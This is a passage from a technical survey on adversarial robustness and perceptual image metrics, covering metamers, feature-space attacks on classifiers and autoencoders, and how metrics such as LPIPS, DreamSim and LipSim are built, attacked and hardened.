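Feather and colleagues also generated metamers from five image networks adversarially trained with pixel norms. For all five, people recognised the metamers significantly better than those of standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. But even the best late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural images. People also chose from only 16 categories, so they could guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

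For speech, the perturbations were added either to the raw waveform or to the cochleagram, a fixed description of how strong each frequency is at each moment, modelled on the inner ear. Training on waveform perturbations made metamers easier to recognise in four of five comparisons with standard networks, and training on cochleagram perturbations made them easier still. A perturbation set defined on fixed features can therefore bring a model closer to human perception than one defined on the raw input, at least when the features are based on knowledge of the human ear.

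More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 image networks, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a modest relationship. Feather and colleagues found stronger evidence by directly comparing two variants of the classifier AlexNet, one that blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution and one whose first stage imitates the brain's visual cortex. Both were about equally robust, but the blurring network's metamers were much easier to recognise.

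A model can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or the reverse, because the two requirements are converses. Robustness requires the model to give the same answer to images that look the same to people, while recognisable metamers require images the model cannot distinguish to mean the same to people. For example, a network that gives one answer to every image is perfectly robust, but any image is a metamer of any other, so its metamers need not be recognisable.

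The metamer test can also be too easy. A feature map that copies the input unchanged passes it but is useless for recognition. Feather and colleagues therefore treat failing the test as evidence against a model, but passing it as only weak evidence in the model's favour.

### How much of image space lies close to a concept?

Metamers show that the wrong images can share a photograph's features, but not how common such images are. Salvatore and colleagues' method of counting independent directions gives some idea. Besides the CIFAR-10 classifiers, they applied it to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into features in the same space and can classify a picture by finding the caption whose features are closest.

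CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for features at right angles. Salvatore and colleagues again searched from random noise until the similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. They then collected many such images and calculated the variance λ in each independent direction. Their main measure of dimension is

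(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure of dimension equals n if the images vary equally in n directions and not at all in others. It was over 135,000 for CLIP's images, out of a possible 150,528, and about 20 for real photographs of the same kinds of scene. The gap also appeared with a second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, which gave at least 3,450 for CLIP's images and about 45 for the photographs.

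The control was a prompt made of random letters. The images that matched it varied in as many directions as the images that matched real descriptions, and both sets looked like noise. The size of the region of images that match a prompt therefore has little to do with what the prompt means.

The threshold of 0.6 is higher than real photographs usually score. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 for a simple prompt about a cat, and white noise scores about 0.25. If we scale all features to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × similarity. The photograph is then 1.18 away from the caption, untreated noise is 1.22 away, and the optimised noise is 0.89 away. The region that Salvatore and colleagues measured therefore typically excludes ordinary photographs, which are farther from the caption. A perturbation set large enough to reach from the caption to a real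 photograph would contain the entire region.

A high dimension also needs careful reading, because it mainly indicates that the region is close to almost any starting point. Each search began from a different noise image, and noise varies in every direction. If the search changes each image only slightly, the results will still vary in nearly every direction. The closeness is still a problem, since an attacker never has far to go. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance with a simplified model of CIFAR-10, in which a region is an ellipsoid placed at random among images of 3,072 numbers. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions, and about 50 if it has all 3,072.

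They tested the connection on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracy. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and random noise was further away from them. For four of the networks, they show which samples look like the intended class:

| Robust accuracy | Dimension of the region | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | None |
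| 60% | 289 for horses, 307 for dogs | Horse and dog |
| 71% | 80 for deer, 133 for dogs, 140 for horses | Deer, dog and horse |

The correlation between robustness and dimension also held for a set of ImageNet networks. A standard ResNet-50 had regions with over 130,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Two differences between the studies may explain why this result appears to conflict with the weak correlation that Feather and colleagues found among adversarially trained networks. Salvatore and colleagues included networks with no robustness at all, which strengthens a correlation, and they measured dimension instead of human recognition. They judged the samples by eye, without a participant study. Both sets of results support the view that training on pixel perturbations reduces the number of meaningless images that share a class's features but leaves a great many.

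### Nearly identical images with distant features

So far the misleading images have looked like noise. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a perfectly ordinary photograph can have the features of a completely different one. They took a source image s and a guide image g, and searched for an image x that solves

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x − s‖∞ < δ

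The features φ were the activations of a layer in an image classifier, usually a late one. With δ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the altered source was hard to distinguish from the original and showed no visible trace of the guide.

They tested the attack on more than 20,000 pairs of images with CaffeNet, an early image classifier. Even with δ = 5, it moved the source's features at least a fifth of the way to the guide's in 99.9 per cent of pairs. With δ = 10, the feature distance between an altered image and its source was smaller than the average distance between two images of the source's class in only 8 per cent of cases. In a sample of 100 pairs, CaffeNet assigned 95 per cent of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's, although the search never used class labels. Other networks assigned 97 to 100 per cent to the guide's class.

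Unstable features can make a robustness guarantee too weak. Suppose the source image shows a dog and the guide image shows a truck. The altered dog looks the same as the original, but its features are far from the original's, so a moderately sized feature ball around the original excludes it. A model could pass every test within that ball and still classify the altered dog as a truck.

The altered dog was often the truck's nearest neighbour in feature space, and much closer to it than real images of the same class usually are to each other. A feature ball around the truck large enough to include another real truck will therefore usually include the altered dog. Requiring the model to answer "truck" throughout this ball causes an invariance failure in the strict sense, because people can see that the altered picture shows a dog.

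Checking for unusual features is unlikely to catch such images. Sabour and colleagues used two statistical tests to compare the altered images' features with those of natural images near the guide, and found them to be typical.

CaffeNet is old, and later networks can resist this attack better. Both AlexNet variants that Feather and colleagues tested were more resistant than the standard version. But the problem remains, as Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack on a vision-language model illustrates. Perceptual metrics computed from network features can also be vulnerable.

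### Attacks on autoencoders

Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025) argue in *ALMA* that much of the apparent robustness of autoencoders comes from weak attacks. Autoencoders can seem more stable than classifiers because attacks on them have often needed more visible perturbations.

Their explanation uses the condition number of a layer, which is the most the layer stretches any small change divided by the least it stretches one. The features 10a and 0.1b from the earlier example have a condition number of 100. A layer with a high condition number can have both problems at once, pushing nearly identical inputs apart in some directions and merging different inputs in others.

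Such a layer can also make the autoencoder look more robust than it is. An attack normally finds which pixels to change by passing a signal backwards from the damaged reconstruction, and it stalls if the layer shrinks that signal almost to nothing. Ramanaik and colleagues get around this by rewarding changes in the intermediate layers as well as in the output, with less weight on layers that have high condition numbers. The other layers then still give the attack a useful direction when the signal from the output fades.

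They tested four autoencoders on images of faces. In the main comparison, a single perturbation had to work on 2,000 images, and the score measured the damage to the reconstructions:

| Autoencoder | Per-pixel limit | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| TC-VAE | 0.07 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| NVAE | 0.05 | 35.6 | 60.1 |
| DiffAE | 0.33 | 89.0 | 99.9 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since the models and image sizes differ. NVAE, which has many layers with high condition numbers, showed the largest increase. DiffAE, in which only the encoder's last layer had a very high condition number, withstood a single shared perturbation until the perturbation became large. When the attack could choose a separate perturbation for each image, limits between 0.04 and 0.08 were enough to badly distort the reconstructions of all four models, even though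 the changes to the input images were hard to see.

A ruined reconstruction doesn't prove that the code moved far, because a decoder with an uneven scale could turn a modest code change into a large visible one. If a guarantee covers a ball around the original code, an encoder that moves the code far lets an invisible change take the image outside the ball, while a decoder that amplifies small code changes may mean the ball contains images that look nothing like the original.

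An unstable encoder can also center the ball on the wrong code. In practice, a system receives the attacked image x′ and can only examine codes around enc(x′). If the attack has moved the image's code among those of another class, the classifier may give the same wrong answer for every code in the ball, and that wrong answer would be certified as stable.

Ramanaik and colleagues propose inserting small filters before the vulnerable layers and training them to remove an attack's effects. The filters reduced the damage from 63.5 to 3.6 for NVAE, but only from 91.7 to 44.7 for DiffAE. An attacker who knows about the filters could try to optimise against them too, and earlier defences have often failed under such attacks. A firmer solution is to limit K, the most that the features can change per unit of pixel change, but this again requires the features to be smooth in a pixel norm.

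### Do several networks mislead less than one?

The evidence on metamers may reflect faults in individual networks rather than in features as such, and Feather and colleagues found some support for this. Like people, other networks generally could not recognise late-stage metamers made from a standard network. Across all stages and models, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network.

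People might also have peculiar blind spots, but nobody can check, because making metamers requires full access to a system's internal activity, and we don't have that for the brain. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture made the networks' blind spots much smaller, so a recognition system doesn't need blind spots as large as the original networks had.

If the blind spots differ between networks, matching several networks at once should rule most of them out. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, switching between networks every ten steps of a 40,000-step search. They used groups of three or four networks and matched layers at about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth.

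Groups of convolutional networks, which build their features from small patches of the image, produced metamers that stayed recognisable even at the late layers. On average, the networks that served as judges recognised 48 per cent of metamers from early layers, 55 per cent from middle layers and 42 per cent from late layers. In most of the earlier experiments, recognition of metamers from late layers had been below 20 per cent. Groups of vision transformers, which compare all parts of the image with each other, did not show the same improvement.

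But the judges were about 25 other networks, not people. Lukas and colleagues rely on the correlation that Feather and colleagues found, which came from metamers of single networks. An image optimised to suit several networks may well suit a similar network for reasons that people don't share, just as adversarial examples often transfer between models. In Lukas and colleagues' own results, metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, with sharp and realistic detail, but the judging networks recognised them poorly. In that case, at least, the networks' scores were a bad guide to how the images looked. The late layers were also at 80 per cent of the depth, whereas Feather and colleagues went to the final stage. A study with human participants could settle whether shared metamers are more recognisable to people.

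There is still a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. With features φ₁ to φₙ from n networks, a combined distance is

d(x, x′)² = ‖φ₁(x) − φ₁(x′)‖² + … + ‖φₙ(x) − φₙ(x′)‖²

Two images are close only if every network gives them similar features, so every image in the perturbation set is also in each single network's set of the same radius. To bring an image of a dog close to one of a truck, an attacker has to match the truck's features in all the networks at once. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder than matching them in one. On average, 54 per cent of the images made for one network were also misclassified by another, but usually not as the guide image's class.

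Combining networks does not help with unstable features. The combined distance is at least as large as the distance in any one network, so an invisible change that moves one network's features a long way still falls outside the set. Averaging the squared distances over four networks would halve a jump that occurs in only one of them, but it would also halve any real difference between two images that shows up in only one.

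## How is a perceptual metric on images built and checked against people?

Building a perceptual metric requires a way to compute distance and a set of human judgments to compare the results with. The oldest perceptual metrics are formulas that researchers designed by hand, and many papers still report them.

### Metrics written by hand

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through a small window that slides over both. At each position it compares three things: the average brightness μ, the contrast σ (the standard deviation of the pixel values), and the structure, meaning whether the same pixels are light or dark in both images. If we leave out some small constants that prevent division by zero, the similarity is

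SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] · [cov / (σσ′)]

where cov is the covariance between the two sets of pixels. Identical windows score 1, and the final value is the average over all windows.

In a window with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 lowers SSIM only to 0.98, while raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 at random lowers it to about 0.67. The two changes are the same size in every pixel norm, but the random one usually looks worse, so SSIM matches perception better than pixel norms do here.

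SSIM can fail when an image is shifted. In the four-pixel example, the stripe and its shifted copy have an SSIM of −1, the lowest possible value, because every light pixel has become dark and every dark pixel light. The stripe and the half-and-half image score 0, so SSIM, like L2, wrongly places the half-and-half image closer to the stripe than the shifted copy. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that SSIM was never designed for geometric changes. They also found that blur was usually involved when two images were close under SSIM but far apart in a neural network's features.

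Colour-difference formulas deal with another weakness of pixel norms, which is that equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. These formulas convert each colour into a lightness L and two colour coordinates, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), chosen so that equal distances look roughly equally different. The simplest is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

This works well for comparing two plain patches of colour. When applied to photographs pixel by pixel, it doesn't account for how the changes are arranged, and shifting a photograph slightly still counts as a large change at edges in the image.

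Transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, multiply the amount of brightness moved by how far it travels. If a white dot on a black background moves by one pixel or by 20, the L2 distance is √2 either way, but the transport distance is 1 or 20. Small shifts of small objects therefore produce small transport distances, as does fine noise, which moves a little brightness between neighbouring pixels. Shifting the four-pixel stripe gives a distance of 2, because two white pixels each move one place, whereas smearing it into uniform grey gives only 1. Basic transport also requires both images to have the same total brightness, so comparing an image with a brighter copy requires an extra term for the difference.

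### LPIPS, step by step

Zhang and colleagues turned to networks that had already learned to recognise objects. Their metric, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares two images as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the activations at several layers, usually five. At each position in a layer, the activations form a list with one number per channel.
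2. Divide each list by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's at the same position, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over all positions in the layer, so that layers with more positions don't count for more.
5. Add up the layers.

As a formula, with ŷ and ŷ₀ for the normalised activations of images x and x₀, this is

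d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l − ŷ₀_l)‖²

H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, w_l holds its weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1. At one position the first image gives (3, 4) and the second gives (6, 8). Both become (0.6, 0.8) after step 2, so the distance there is zero. Only the balance between channels affects the distance, not the overall strength of the response. If the second image gives (4, 3) instead, the normalised lists differ by 0.2 in each channel and the position contributes 0.08.

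This formula gives a squared distance. Laidlaw and colleagues use its square root, the feature distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, so a limit of 0.5 in their version corresponds to 0.25 in this one.

If the weights are all set to 1, the metric needs no human data. Zhang and colleagues also learned the weights from people's choices. A small extra network predicted which of two altered copies people would pick, given each copy's distance from the original, and training adjusted the weights to improve the prediction. The weights could not be negative, because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two images. For AlexNet, about half of the 1,152 weights were exactly zero after training, including 80 per cent of those in the first layer and 28 per cent in the fifth. A change that affects only the channels with zero weight adds nothing to the distance.

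### Two tests with people

In the forced-choice test, a person sees an original and two altered versions and picks the version that is more like the original. A metric agrees with the person if it gives that version the smaller distance from the original. The question is easy, and people took about three seconds to answer it, but they can decide for themselves whether colour or shape matters more.

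In the just-noticeable-difference test, a person sees two images in quick succession and says whether they were the same, a question with a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues showed each image for one second with a quarter-second gap, then checked whether the pairs people confused were the ones with the smallest distances under the metric.

The Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS) contains 484,000 forced-choice judgements and 28,800 same-or-different judgements. The images are 64 by 64 pixel patches, small enough that people attend to texture and colour instead of subject matter. Some of the altered versions have ordinary damage such as noise, blur, small warps and compression. Others come from networks trained to restore damaged images, or from real programs for tasks such as sharpening video and colouring black-and-white photographs.

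Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. But the forced-choice test can miss a fault that matters for defining robustness. If a metric's values were ten times as large for dark photographs as for bright ones, no single limit ε would suit both kinds. The metric's forced-choice score would be unchanged, because each choice only compares two distances from the same original. The same-or-different test can reveal the fault because it ranks pairs from different originals together.

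### How often do metrics agree with people?

People often disagree in the forced-choice test, so a metric is scored by the share of people who made the same choice. If four of five people choose version A, a metric that chooses A scores 80 per cent, and one that guesses at random scores 50 per cent on average. A person who chose A with 80 per cent probability would average 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. The human score is therefore not a ceiling, because a metric that always predicted the majority choice would beat it.

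| Metric | Artificial damage | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, learned weights (LPIPS) | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained on human choices | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |

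SSIM did no better than L2 overall. LPIPS with learned weights closed about 83 per cent of the gap between guessing and human agreement, compared with 55 per cent for L2. Most of the gain came from using a trained network, and learning weights from the human choices added less than one point. Retraining the whole network on those choices improved agreement with people on the kinds of damage seen in training, but slightly reduced it on the output of real programs.

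A network trained to generate images, without class labels, scored 68.4 per cent, almost as much as AlexNet. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, offer a partial explanation. They showed several networks striped patterns and measured how each channel responded as the stripes became finer or turned. Some channels reacted most to changes in fineness where human vision is most sensitive, and responded selectively to particular orientations. Distances computed from these channels matched human judgements better than distances from the channels that scored lowest on both properties.

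A better classifier isn't always a better metric, however. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that a large version of CLIP matched people's judgments less often than two smaller ones.

### Looking the same and showing a similar thing

Most people would call two photographs of a dog in different poses similar, even though they are easy to tell apart. BAPPS provides little information about such cases, because each altered patch shows the same content as its original. To cover them, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected the NIGHTS dataset in *DreamSim*. An image generator produced 100,000 groups of three pictures, each group from a single short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures in a group differed in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects.

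People then made the usual forced choice over ten rounds. Fu and colleagues dropped a group of images as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes, and the final dataset contains only the roughly 20,000 groups with at least six unanimous votes. They wanted judgements that people make instinctively and share, but the filter removed four-fifths of the groups, including the hardest cases.

Fu and colleagues' metric, DreamSim, joins the features of three large networks, DINO and two versions of CLIP, and measures the angle between the combined features of two images. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with people on 90.8 per cent of test groups. They then fine-tuned the networks to make the picture people had chosen closer than the other by a set margin. The number of parameters trained was less than 1 per cent of the number in the networks, and agreement rose to 96.2 per cent. This figure isn't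 comparable with LPIPS's 69.8 per cent on BAPPS, because NIGHTS was designed to include only groups on which people agree.

Croce and colleagues tested newer metrics on both datasets. They treated each forced choice as having one correct answer, so their BAPPS figures are probably not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Metric | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, hardened against attacks and trained on BAPPS | 71.6% | 72.8% |
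| CLIP | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4% | 71.2% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained, then fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 74.9% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 73.1% |

DreamSim had the highest agreement on NIGHTS, but adversarially trained networks did better on BAPPS, where another version of CLIP reached 75.1 per cent. The adversarial training used pixel perturbations of up to 4/255 and no human judgements of similarity, yet it brought the features closer to human perception, much as it made Feather and colleagues' metamers easier to recognise. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that carry little meaning.

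Fine-tuning on human choices can also make a metric worse at related tasks. Croce and colleagues used their metrics to detect pornographic images by matching each image to the most similar one in a labelled collection. The adversarially trained CLIP recognised 92.2 per cent of the pornographic images before fine-tuning on NIGHTS and 85.0 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on harmless images fell from 88.6 to 78.4 per cent.

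"Similar" can mean at least three things here: people can't see a difference between two pictures, the pictures look alike, or they show the same kind of object. Training on NIGHTS improved agreement with people on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS, where people pick the odd one out among different objects. Fu and colleagues also found that DreamSim's choices depended more on the foreground than on the background, and changed little when they mirrored the original picture.

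A definition of robustness must specify whether the perturbation set includes only invisible changes or also harmless visible ones. If it includes only invisible changes, the metric needs a limit below which people see no difference. NIGHTS provides little evidence for such a limit, since most of its pictures are visibly different. If the set also includes harmless visible changes, a broader metric such as DreamSim is more suitable, but the limit must be low enough to exclude images of another class. The forced choices in NIGHTS don't test this, because all three pictures in a group come from the same category. Nobody had to judge, for example, whether changing a dog into a wolf is a bigger change than turning the dog's head.

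### Similar in what respect?

Sometimes no overall ranking of similarity is right. For example, a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick the odd one out of three generated pictures, once for each of several aspects, such as lighting, pose or background. They collected about a million votes on 24,000 groups of pictures and used them to train TPIPS, a vision-language model that takes two pictures and a description of the aspect. During training, the similarity of two pictures is used as the score for the third being the odd one out.

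Two people gave the same answer 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. LPIPS matched people's answers 46.2 per cent of the time and DreamSim 50.5 per cent. Neither can use the aspect as input, so each had to give the same answer for every aspect of a group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the aspect, reached 58.4 per cent, and TPIPS reached 64.7 per cent. On images from 17 programs not used in training, TPIPS fell 10.0 points below human agreement and the best existing model fell 15.8 points below.

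A metric of this kind could suit robustness well, because engineers often know which aspects of an image are irrelevant to a task. For a classifier that recognises car models, they could measure similarity in shape and ignore paint colour. But TPIPS doesn't fully separate one aspect from another. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare images by the number of objects, a picture of two ducks scored as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two other things. TPIPS also takes much more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim, which is a serious drawback for adversarial training because it needs many distance calculations per image.

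### Where metrics and people disagree

Rotations, shifts and changes of size are common in everyday vision but rare in image-quality datasets. To measure how people perceive them, Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, altered 24 photographs by nine levels each of rotation, horizontal shift, enlargement and random noise. In a laboratory, 105 people saw two pairs of images at a time and chose the pair with the larger difference. From more than 20,000 choices, the researchers estimated how large each change looks, using the inconsistency of people's answers as the unit. The resulting scale measures the size of perceived differences, which an ordinary forced choice only ranks.

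The dataset shows what a good metric would have to reproduce, although it contains no scores for LPIPS or any other metric. Earlier research found that people start to notice a rotation at 3.6 degrees and a shift at 0.23 degrees of visual angle. For the photographs in this experiment, that shift is about 15 pixels out of 454. A pixel ball small enough to exclude visible noise would also exclude shifts of this size, which people barely notice.

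Perceived difference grew roughly in proportion to the amount of rotation, shift or enlargement. In one photograph, a rotation of 2 degrees measured 0.55 units and one of 18 degrees measured 4.92, almost nine times as much. L2 distance, by contrast, tends to rise quickly with a shift and then level off once the shift is larger than the details in the picture. For noise, perceived difference rose steeply at first and then flattened. Some of that flattening occurs because the noise levels were spaced in equal steps of variance. The L2 size of noise grows with the square root of its variance, so it flattens too.

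The same change also looked larger in some photographs than in others. Rotation was more noticeable in a picture with a clear horizon, and noise in a picture with smooth areas. If a metric has one limit for all images, its value must therefore depend on the photograph as well as on the change.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, measured the limit of visibility more directly. They used people's answers to set the size of each change to a photograph. Each change shifted the statistics of an early, middle or late layer of an adversarially trained network. Participants saw the original and the altered version in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it was. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The procedure settled on changes for which people answered correctly about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per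 cent for guessing.

At that point all the changes are equally hard to see, so an ideal metric would give them the same value. SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS (the measure by Ding and colleagues) all gave larger distances to changes made through the early layer than to those made through the late one. So no single LPIPS limit can separate visible changes from invisible ones. A limit high enough to allow the barely visible early-layer changes also allows late-layer changes that people can see clearly. Lowering it to exclude those also excludes early-layer changes that nobody would notice.

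Kamao and colleagues tested only eight people, who saw the pictures for a fifth of a second, between 4 and 12 degrees away from where they were looking. The study was about human vision, not LPIPS, and the size of the mismatch may be different when people look straight at an image. For early and middle layers, changes had to be larger to be visible at 8 degrees from the centre of gaze than at 4. LPIPS can't account for this because it receives only the two images and no information about where a person is looking.

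### What a low value proves

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much an attack could change any single pixel value and found lower LPIPS and DISTS values in selected tests on ImageNet photographs. They take this as evidence of less measured distortion, and explicitly not as evidence that people can't see the changes. Other researchers often report low LPIPS values for their adversarial images as a sign that people won't notice the changes.

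One reason for this caution is that the LPIPS formula averages over positions. It squares each difference before averaging, so a layer contributes 0.01 if 1 per cent of its positions change by 1 and the rest stay the same, and also if every position changes by 0.1. The first change could be a conspicuous mark in one corner of the picture, and the second could be an alteration of the whole picture too faint for anyone to see.

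The agreement rates don't rule out such exceptions, because they are averages over images that researchers altered without trying to fool the metric. An adversary who searches for a visible change with a low LPIPS value is looking for cases where the metric and people disagree.

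## Can a perceptual metric itself be fooled, and can it be hardened?

LPIPS, DreamSim and most other recent perceptual metrics compute distances from a neural network's features, so an attacker can manipulate these metrics much as they would a classifier. An attacker might do this to get a banned image past a filter or a copied image past a copyright check.

### Reversing a metric's choice

The forced-choice test gives the attacker a clear goal. Let x be the original and x₀ and x₁ two altered versions, and suppose that people and the metric d agree that x₁ is closer to x. The attacker leaves both versions alone and looks for a small change δ to the original:

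maximise d(x + δ, x₁) − d(x + δ, x₀) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the result is positive, because the metric then gives x₀ the smaller distance. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this search that treats the two distances as a classifier's scores and increases the classifier's loss. DreamSim's agreement with people on NIGHTS fell from 96.2 per cent to 46.3 per cent with an L2 limit of 0.5, to 16.7 per cent with a limit of 1, and to 0.9 per cent with a limit of 2. An L2 change of 2, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

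Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, altered the version closer to the original rather than the original itself. They used 12,227 image groups from BAPPS on which all the human judges had agreed, and let each pixel value change by up to about 4 shades. This reversed 78 per cent of the correct choices made by the AlexNet version of LPIPS, 54 per cent of SSIM's, 24 per cent of L2's and 21 per cent of DISTS's. Changing a single pixel reversed 82 per cent of LPIPS's correct choices.

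The figure for L2 is a useful baseline. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation can't change an L2 distance by more than its own L2 size, so the attack can reverse L2's ranking of the two versions only when their distances are nearly equal. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that the metric's values jumped. To test for jumps, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 photographs to move their features as far as possible, using perturbations with an L2 size of at most 1. The altered photographs were at an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, a distance DreamSim also gives for pictures of different things.

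*E-LPIPS* (2019) describes an attack in the other direction, which pulls an image towards a completely different one while holding its LPIPS distance from the original fixed. Some of the resulting images looked nothing like the original. The paper's remedy is to average LPIPS over many random transformations of the images. With this averaging, the same search moved images only about a fifth as far in L2, but other attacks can still succeed. Ghildyal and Liu warped images slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, and the same images reversed 21 per cent of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 6 per cent for the VGG version of LPIPS.

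### Three repairs

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to the metric. R-LPIPS relearns LPIPS's channel weights w while an attacker alters one of the two versions. With g for the small network that predicts people's choices and h for the share of people who chose each version, the objective is:

minimise over w and g the average of max { L(g(d_w(x, x₀ + δ), d_w(x, x₁)), h) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

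The AlexNet features stay fixed, so training can give less weight to the channels that an attacker moves most easily, but it can't make any channel more stable. The gain was correspondingly small. Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, an attack on one version within 8/255 lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 69.8 to 59.9 per cent, and R-LPIPS's from 69.2 to 62.4 per cent.

Other results for R-LPIPS look better but are harder to interpret. Changes of at most 0.05 per pixel raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly every test photograph, and Ghazanfari and colleagues treat 0.5 as the point where people notice a difference. R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS. But retraining the weights can change the metric's scale. Halving every weight would divide all distances by four without changing which of two images is closer to a reference, so 0.5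 may not represent the same perceptual difference in both metrics.

In LipSim, the features f are guaranteed to change by at most 1 per unit of L2 pixel change, because Ghazanfari and colleagues built the network from layers that never increase the difference between two inputs. They trained it to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS. The features always have length 1 (LipSim returns no answer if they come out too short, which never happened on NIGHTS), and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features.

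Let M be the gap between the two distances that LipSim compares. Changing the original by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, and this changes the gap by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖. No perturbation smaller than

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

can therefore reverse the choice. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2 and the features of the two versions are 0.5 apart, the choice is safe up to R = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The general margin theorem that Brau and colleagues state would guarantee only 0.05 here, because it ignores how close the two versions are to each other.

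The version of LipSim with the strongest guarantees agreed with people on 82.9 per cent of NIGHTS groups. It was certifiably correct on 66.4 per cent at a radius of 0.14, 44.9 per cent at 0.28 and 23.5 per cent at 0.42. On BAPPS, the corresponding certified figures were 31.2, 15.1 and 6.8 per cent. Even the largest radius is tiny, allowing an attacker to change 11,664 of an image's 150,528 numbers by one shade each.

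Croce and colleagues started from encoders that already made good metrics, CLIP and DINO, and fine-tuned the whole network. Their main method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy φ_orig of the encoder and trains φ as follows:

minimise over φ the average of max { ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖² : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 }

FARE trains an encoder to match its features for every perturbed image to the original encoder's features for the clean one. If these differ by at most e for every image in the perturbation ball, any two images in the ball have features at most 2e apart. FARE needs neither class labels nor human judgements. An alternative, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels to train CLIP to match each perturbed image to the caption for its class.

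Croce and colleagues compared the repairs by attacking the original image in the same way for every metric:

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 of 3 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
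| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| The same CLIP after FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
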